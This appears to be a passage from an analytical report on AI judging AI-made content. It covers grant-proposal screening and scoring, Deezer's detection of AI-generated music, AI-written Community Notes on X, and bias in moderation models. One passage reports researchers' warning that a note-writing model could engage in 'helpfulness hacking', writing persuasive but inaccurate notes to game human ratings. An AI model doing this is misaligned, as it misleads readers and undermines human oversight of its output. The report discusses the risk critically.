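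These rules limit the use of AI to judge AI-written applications, but it is hard to know how well they work. At ICML, 506 reviewers were caught using language models after agreeing not to. Grant reviews are usually confidential, so outsiders can't check them with a detector. Wilsdon expects reviewers to use the same AI agents as applicants.

A small experiment suggests what could happen if they did. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) took eight research ideas from experts. For each idea, a researcher working on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and three models from 2025 wrote plans too. Four human reviewers, who did not know which plans came from AI, gave both sets of plans an average of about 3.5 out of 5. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also gave the human plans about 3.5, but they gave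 the AI plans about 4.4.

The two models also identified the author of every plan as human or AI, so they may have been rewarding AI authorship. But asking one of them to rate the plans before guessing the authors made no significant difference. The models may also have followed the marking criteria too literally. The criteria rewarded awareness of risks and a clear timeline, and the reviewers noticed that AI plans often had a boilerplate risk-management step and round-number schedules. There were only eight human plans, each limited to 300 words of methods, so the gap may differ for full proposals.

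The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona uses AI to screen proposals for biomedical research. Three algorithms, trained on successful applications from earlier years, flag proposals with little chance of success, and two people check each one flagged. In the 2025 round, the algorithms flagged 122 of 714 proposals, and the human reviewers restored 46 of them, according to *Nature*'s *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. The foundation rejected the other 76 and sent 638 to specialists, who chose 34 for funding.

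The people who checked the flagged proposals disagreed with the algorithms 38% of the time, so the human check matters, but it uses up some of the time that screening saves. Sandström and Thelwall say that a full review takes three detailed expert reports. Rejecting 76 proposals early therefore saved 228 detailed reports but required 244 quick checks. The scheme saves effort only because a quick check takes much less time than a detailed report.

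The 76 rejected proposals can't have included many that would have won. Of the proposals that went to full review, 5.3% won funding, so 76 chosen at random would have included about four winners. The true number is probably lower, but finding out would require sending some rejected proposals to full review. It would also help to know how many of the 46 restored proposals won. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, cites evidence from a national programme in India that automated screening can wrongly exclude promising proposals.

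Training on past winners could also disadvantage unusual proposals in both writing and screening, if AI helps applicants imitate previously funded work and an algorithm scores the resulting proposals higher. The foundation's human checks may prevent some of this. Its paper, *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (2024), also describes plans to make the algorithms more accountable and let rejected applicants challenge the result.

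UKRI is still testing whether AI can judge proposals at all. It let outside researchers use 2,267 proposals from 2023 in a secure system without internet access. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six models score them. The best was Google's Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized model that can run on a funder's own computers. The researchers averaged ten of its scores for each proposal and compared the resulting ranking with the human ranking.

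| Average rank correlation with | Gemma 3 27B | Another person in the same role |
|---|---|---|
| **An individual reviewer** | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| **An individual panel member** | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Gemma predicted a reviewer's opinion nearly as well as another reviewer did, mainly because reviewers agree so little. It was much worse at predicting the opinions of panel members, who compare many proposals and have already read the reviews. The comparison put Gemma at somewhat of a disadvantage because it was given only two sections of each proposal, and larger models might do better. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that AI scores could help identify the weakest proposals or replace one reviewer, but not the panel.

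The models' scores also varied far less than people's. In one group of 524 proposals, scored on a six-point scale, the standard deviation was 0.82 for the reviewers and 0.29 for Gemma. Averaging ten scores accounts for some of the difference. A funder could still rank proposals by such scores, but a fixed pass mark would separate them poorly.

UKRI plans a further trial that will compare AI's conclusions on past applications with the decisions people made. The trial is one of eight measures it is introducing from October 2026. Using old proposals is safe for applicants, but it can't show how well AI would judge proposals that people had revised to score well with it. Applicants in 2023 had no reason to write for an AI evaluator.

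### Limits on applications

Other responses aim to reduce the number of proposals or to change what funders judge. Since September 25, 2025, the NIH has accepted no more than six applications a year from any one investigator. This stops people from sending dozens of AI-written proposals, and the NIH expects it to affect relatively few investigators. The limit favours researchers who concentrate on a few proposals over heads of large laboratories with many projects. But a limit per person does little when more people apply, as the European Commission says happened with the Marie Curie fellowships.

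Under the same policy, the NIH will not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as applicants' original ideas. If it detects AI after making an award, it can refer the researcher for a misconduct investigation and end the grant. The policy does not define "substantially", and detectors have trouble distinguishing polished text from generated text. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded* (2026), Rees calls such bans unenforceable and warns of many false positives. A strict ban would favour people who write English easily and people who are good at hiding their AI use. UKRI instead asks applicants to disclose substantial AI use and says this will not affect the assessment, but it forbids them to generate whole sections without human involvement.

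Some review panels at the European Research Council (ERC) now receive more than 250 proposals, up from 50 to 150 in the past, according to *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding* (Leptin, 2026). On April 16, 2026, the ERC announced that it would limit repeat applications by adding a year to the waiting periods for applicants with low scores. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, according to The Transmitter's *European Research Council backtracks on stricter grant resubmission rules*. By April 29 the ERC had withdrawn the change for its main grants, though it kept wider restrictions for Synergy Grants, which go to groups of researchers. The main grants still follow the older rules, which bar people from applying in 2027 if their proposal gets the lowest grade in 2025 or 2026, or the middle grade in 2026.

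A waiting period penalises hasty applications, and AI can't easily reduce that penalty. The expected penalty is also higher for applicants who are likely to score low, which is close to Spence's condition for an informative signal. But this depends on the score being reliable. If luck decides much of it, the rule also shuts out good researchers who were unlucky. The rule favours first-time applicants and people with permanent jobs, who can wait more easily. Munger, whose own ERC proposal about political influencers had failed, objects that waiting can make a topical project out of date.

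UKRI is instead trying to recruit more reviewers through distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. In a pilot, this cut the time from deadline to decision by 53–65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). This helps applicants who need a quick answer, but it also means that people judge their rivals. Someone who used AI to write a proposal may also be tempted to use it for the reviews, even if the rules forbid it.

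### Lotteries, interviews and track records

Bulla and Mikula suggest that funders stop trying to rank excellent proposals precisely and consider drawing lots. Some funders already choose partly at random among proposals that pass a quality check. This helps newcomers and people with unusual ideas who pass the check, because reviewers' prejudices no longer affect the final choice. It hurts applicants whom a good panel would have recognised as better than the rest.

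The quality check has to exclude enough proposals to be useful. About 95% of the 17,000 Marie Curie applications would pass the present threshold, leaving some 16,000 people to compete for 1,610 fellowships. Each would have about a one-in-ten chance, nearly the same as in a lottery open to everyone. Munger adds that a lottery encourages people to enter as many times as they can. When producing a passable proposal with AI takes almost no effort, a lottery therefore needs a strict limit on entries. The engineer Bram Nauta objects to the idea of a lottery in *Lottery proposals* (2026), arguing that science will suffer if funders discourage expert judgment.

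Interviews keep that judgment and make it harder for applicants to win a grant with a proposal they don't understand. The ERC already interviews shortlisted applicants. UKRI plans to use interviews for higher-risk awards and forbids generative AI during them. The main problem is capacity. Interviewing all 17,000 Marie Curie applicants for half an hour each, with three people on each panel, would take reviewers 25,500 hours. Interviews are therefore practical mainly after a first selection, which would still depend on the written proposals. Interviews also favour confident speakers and can disadvantage people answering in a foreign language.

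Rees and Wilsdon propose shifting attention from the proposal to the researchers and their earlier work. They suggest using AI to build a profile of each applicant's publications, collaborations and methods, and to check whether the record supports the claims in the proposal. A long record is much harder to produce quickly than a good proposal. Qian and Yu's model also tends to support relying on the record when people differ greatly in their ability to polish an application.

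Giving more weight to an applicant's record clearly favours established scientists, especially those whose past funding helped them build one. Rees and Wilsdon acknowledge the risk to early-career researchers, people at less prestigious institutions and those working in new fields, and Rees says funders should judge a record by what is reasonable at the person's career stage. Even so, a young researcher with a good idea and few papers would have less chance to make up for a short record with an excellent proposal.

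Track records may not stay reliable either. AI also makes papers easier to write, so a long list of publications may not mean that a young researcher understands the field, as in Pal and Park's model. Funders would have to read some of the papers closely instead of counting them or having a model summarise them, and they would need the same scarce experts who now review proposals.

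## Platforms that use AI to filter AI-made content

The music-streaming service Deezer receives more AI-made songs in five hours than the Marie Curie fellowships received applications in 2025. No panel of experts could listen to that many songs, so software does most of the filtering.

A platform's filter can detect whether AI made a piece of content, or it can judge whether the content is harmful, false or useful. The results can differ, because people enjoy some AI-generated songs and write many false posts themselves. Deezer's filter detects AI-generated music. The social network X uses AI to judge drafts of AI-written fact-checks, but its users decide which fact-checks everyone sees.

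### How Deezer treats AI-made songs

In August 2025, Deezer was receiving nearly 30,000 AI-made tracks a day, according to Michigan Public (2025). Deezer's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the number was nearly 90,000, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. The share first passed half in July 2026, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

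When Deezer's detector classifies a track as fully AI-generated, the company labels it, stops recommending it and keeps it off its editorial playlists. Listeners can still search for and play the track. Deezer plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that hides such tracks from search results too. AI therefore generates the tracks and screens them, as in a closed loop, but the detector doesn't assess their quality.

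Wendel reports that these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fake. If both figures applied at the same time, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up 0.15–0.45% of all streams. Deezer pays no royalties on plays it identifies as fake.

Deezer never recommends AI music, so such a small audience doesn't show that listeners dislike it. The policy can also raise the share of plays that are fake. Suppose that while Deezer still recommends AI tracks, half of their plays are fake, with 850 fake and 850 genuine. If Deezer then stops recommending them and genuine plays fall to 150 as a result, the same 850 fake plays make up 85% of the total.

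Deezer concludes that people upload these tracks mainly to commit fraud. Its head of research, Manuel Moussallam, told Michigan Public that much of the material was essentially spam. But the 85% is a share of plays, not of tracks or uploaders, so a few people using software to play songs automatically could account for most of it. Excluding these tracks from recommendations also affects amateurs who generate songs for fun.

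### Small error rates and large numbers

Suppose a service receives 180,000 tracks a day, half of them AI-made. Its detector wrongly tags 0.1% of human tracks as AI-made and misses 1% of AI tracks. Each day it tags 90 human tracks by mistake and lets 900 AI tracks through. About one tag in a thousand is wrong, which adds up to about 33,000 wrongly tagged human tracks a year.

The same detector's tags would be less reliable on a service where only 1% of the 180,000 tracks were AI-made. It would correctly tag 1,782 AI tracks and wrongly tag 178 human ones, so one tag in eleven would be wrong. To judge a detector, a platform therefore needs to know both its error rates and how common AI content is among the platform's uploads.

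Deezer reports lower error rates than those in the example. Deezer (2026) estimates that its detector misses 0.2% of AI tracks, and the sales page *Detect AI music* gives a false-alarm rate below 0.01%. If 90,000 tracks of each kind arrived each day, the detector would miss 180 AI tracks and wrongly tag fewer than nine human ones. Deezer sells the detector to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in reporting low error rates. It says tests with partners such as the French rights society Sacem were successful, but gives no error rates from them.

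Outside researchers have tested a detection method that Deezer's scientists published, but not the company's live system. The method looks for regular peaks that many generators leave in the frequencies of a recording. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ten other detectors on music from ten generators, including the popular services Suno and Udio. On new songs from the same collections used for training, its accuracy averaged 97.6% across human and AI music. Several other detectors scored above 99%.

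The results were much worse on 8,672 unfamiliar songs, all uploaded before 2010 and so certainly made by people. Deezer's published method did best, but still flagged 5.6% of them as AI. The next best detector flagged about 20%, and most of the others flagged more than 40%, including some that had been nearly perfect on the first test. Those detectors had apparently learned what the human songs in one collection sounded like rather than what human music sounds like in general.

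At a false-alarm rate of 5.6%, Deezer would wrongly tag about 5,000 human tracks a day. The live system may well be better, because the company has more data and the researchers used clips of only ten seconds, but 5.6% is more than 500 times the advertised rate. An independent test of the live system on old recordings would show how much of that gap is real.

Detectors can also miss songs from generators they were not trained on. Liu and colleagues tested this by leaving one generator at a time out of the training data, and Deezer's method missed many songs from several of the omitted generators. They suspect the method has a low false-alarm rate partly because it tends to label doubtful songs as human-made. In 2025 Deezer's tool could recognise only songs from certain generators, but the company says it has since made progress on detecting songs from others without training examples. Developers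 of detectors have to keep up with new generators, whose makers may simply be trying to produce better music rather than evade detection.

Listeners can't easily correct the detector's mistakes. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned in November 2025, 97% could not tell two AI songs from one human song. They did worse than chance, since someone who guessed separately about each song would get all three right one time in eight. Either the AI songs sounded especially human, or the survey counted "don't know" answers as wrong.

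### Songs that are partly AI-made

Deezer labels only tracks that are fully AI-generated, but many musicians use AI for just part of a song. Liu and colleagues tested detectors on human compositions that a model had remixed, and counted a detector as wrong if it classified one as human-made. The method from Deezer missed 36.8% of these remixes, and the best detector missed none. Under Deezer's policy, though, that detector might be a poor choice, because it would tag every human composition that had been remixed with AI.

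Detectors could look for AI in each part of a recording instead of in the recording as a whole. *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026) describes a system that checks vocals and accompaniment separately. The paper reports a significant number of false positives and says artists need a way to challenge a result, especially when it could cost them money.

Being able to appeal is particularly important for musicians without an established audience. They depend more on recommendations than a famous band, whose fans will search for its new song, and they may never find out why nobody is listening. Deezer has published no figures on how many artists it has tagged by mistake. There is also no field evidence on whether the policy has raised human musicians' income or helped listeners find music they like.

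### How AI-written notes reach readers on X

Community Notes is X's system for adding context to misleading posts. Volunteers propose short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the calculation, which predicts each rating as

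rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The product f_u × f_n measures how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score.

In an invented example, 90 raters lean one way (f_u = 1) and 10 lean the other (f_u = −1). The average μ is 0.5, and all the raters are equally generous. A partisan note is liked by 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority, so it gets 82 favourable ratings out of 100. But viewpoint (f_n = 0.4) fully explains why each group's ratings differ from the average, so the note's helpfulness score is 0. A neutral note that 75% of each group likes gets fewer favourable ratings, 75, but a higher score, 0.25.

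Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed letting AI write notes while only people rate them. They warned that a model might learn to game the ratings through "helpfulness hacking", writing notes that persuade raters without being accurate. The scoring formula can't prevent this if a false note persuades both sides. They also warned that AI could produce more notes than volunteers have time to rate.

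X admitted its first AI writer in September 2025. A developer has to enrol an account as an AI Note Writer, according to developer documentation from X, and then pass automated tests. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the tests, which cover an account's 50 most recent notes:

- **Links:** at least 95% of the notes must have web links that work.
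- **Abuse:** a classifier must find at least 98% of the notes free of harassment and abuse.
- **Relevance and neutrality:** a model called ClaimOpinion predicts whether people will find a note helpful, from whether it addresses the post's claims without giving an opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of notes that people had rated helpful, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

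None of these tests checks whether a note is true. A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the note, and a false statement can be relevant and neutral in tone. The tests also reject few writers. Of 65 accounts that began the process, 13 never submitted 50 notes, five failed the ClaimOpinion test, and the other 47 passed. Of those 47, 15 never published a note.

Human ratings then determine how much an AI writer may publish. X takes the number of the writer's notes that people found helpful, subtracts the number they found unhelpful, and divides by the writer's total number of notes, including those on which raters reached no consensus. A writer that scores 10% may publish 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may publish 500. Human writers average about 1.4% by the same measure.

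### AI checks before people see a note

The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer, which uses two versions of the company's Grok model. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful. Miller and colleagues built it and work for the company that owns X.

Each version of Grok drafts up to three notes on a post, and the system keeps the draft that ClaimOpinion scores highest, then puts it through more AI checks. Of the drafts on posts that users had most often asked X to check, 28% passed, compared with 12% on the posts with the least demand. Of the posts for which the system submitted a note, only about one in ten ended up with one that people rated helpful. Volunteers make the final decision, but only on notes that an AI evaluator has already let through.

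Another model filters posts by whether they are worth a note. X can see some of this filter's mistakes because people can write notes on any post, whereas an employer learns nothing about the applicants it rejects. The filter kept 17% of the posts in the largest feed, and it discarded about a quarter of the posts in that feed that had a human-written note raters found helpful. The AI system may get another chance to write notes on some of these, because posts can reappear in a smaller feed as more users ask about them.

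The checks save volunteers' time. The Community Writer produced more than half of the helpful notes while receiving only 22% of all ratings, partly because it deletes notes that get poor early ratings. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a newer system, Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions.

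### What raters think of the notes

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast looked for evidence, and GPT-5-mini wrote the notes. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings by X's volunteers to compare the AI's 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same set of posts.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
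| **Median number of ratings** | 22 | 51 |
| **Reached "helpful" status** | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| **Reached "not helpful" status** | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| **Tagged as citing good sources** | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| **Tagged as not needed** | 36.6% | 25.7% |

Each tag figure is the share of ratings in which raters chose that tag, out of those where they could choose it. The figures cover only posts that had both kinds of note.

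Fewer AI notes than human notes reached helpful status, but an AI writer could see a post only after enough users had asked for a note, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. X's scoring formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The difference in how many reached helpful status was then small enough to be due to chance.

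Individual raters also scored the AI notes higher, by about 10 points out of 100 among politically neutral raters, nearly as much among left-leaning raters, and only about 1 point among right-leaning raters. They did so even though X labels the notes as AI-written. In the experiment on Queneau's prose, by contrast, people marked down passages labelled as AI.

Raters' most distinctive complaint about AI notes was that they weren't needed. The model often corrected jokes, satire and personal opinions as if they were factual claims. A test that compares finished notes on misleading posts would miss this mistake, because it doesn't test the decision to write a note.

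Neither this study nor the one by Miller and colleagues measures whether the notes were accurate. Li and Bakker found that the AI cited somewhat more reliable websites, but a note can misreport a reliable source. Miller and colleagues cite earlier research that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes before X allowed AI writers. Without a similar check on AI notes, nobody can say whether a helpful rating predicts accuracy as well as it used to.

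### Whether AI notes replace human ones

The number of helpful notes a day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Miller and colleagues describe the AI notes as adding to human work, and report that on 42% of posts with a helpful note, no person had proposed one. They take this to mean that volunteers were satisfied with the AI's note. But volunteers may also have held back because the AI had already proposed a note. When the Community Writer and someone else both had notes on a post, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time.

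People appear to be writing fewer helpful notes, judging by the published figures. For every 100 helpful notes a day before AI writers arrived, there were 186 a year later. If the Community Writer's share was still 52%, as in June, it wrote about 97 of them. That would leave 89 for everyone else, including other AI writers, so people would have written at least 11% fewer than before. The share may have changed over the summer, and volunteers may have lost interest for reasons unrelated to AI, but Li and colleagues had warned that AI might discourage human writers.

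Readers may still be better off. Miller and colleagues cite research finding that reposts of a misleading post fall by 46% once it has a note, so adding more notes faster could prevent many reposts. But the system could come to depend on AI for ordinary posts while losing the volunteers it needs for breaking news and jokes. No study has yet weighed this benefit against this risk.

### Whether moderation models penalise AI text

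Language models that choose between two texts often pick the AI-written one. Filters that look for false content may have the opposite bias. In 2023, Jinyan Su and colleagues reported that fake-news detectors tended to flag AI-written articles as fake, even when they were true, and to miss fake news written by people. The researchers attributed this to distinctive patterns in the language of AI-written text.

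A detector could learn a bias against AI-written articles from its training data. Suppose nine in ten of the AI-written articles in that data are fake, compared with half of the human-written ones. The detector would then classify that data more accurately by treating AI style as a sign of fakery. But once honest journalists start using AI to polish their articles, it would wrongly label some of their work as fake.

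That study tested older classifiers, so its finding may not apply to the language models that now moderate content. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) is more recent, but it may not offer a reliable comparison either. It tested moderation tools, including OpenAI's and Meta's Llama Guard, on hateful messages written by a GPT model and on a large collection of human posts. The tools' average F1 score, which combines the share of harmful messages a tool catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was about 0.92 on the AI-written set. On the human posts, OpenAI's tool scored 0.77 and Llama Guard 0.74.

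This doesn't establish a bias in either direction, because the two sets contain different messages. The AI-written hate may be more explicit. Some of the human posts also have doubtful labels. For example, a remark about having eaten yellow snow as a child is labeled unsafe, so a tool that reasonably allows it is counted as making an error.

A fair test would take posts by people, have a model reword them without changing their meaning, and check whether an AI moderator's decisions change. It would need harmless posts as well as harmful ones, since a moderator that flags more AI text could be catching more abuse or wrongly flagging more harmless posts. It would also need current models, and posts by people who know a filter will screen them. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed tests can overstate how reliable moderation models are against writers who adapt.

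X's admission tests provide a little field evidence on whether classifiers are biased against AI prose. The classifier that checks AI-written notes for abuse was trained on notes written by people, so a strong bias should have kept some AI writers out. None of the 52 accounts that submitted enough notes appears to have failed that test. But fact-checks are usually polite, and a classifier that doesn't flag them might still treat an AI-polished complaint or joke differently from one a person wrote unaided.
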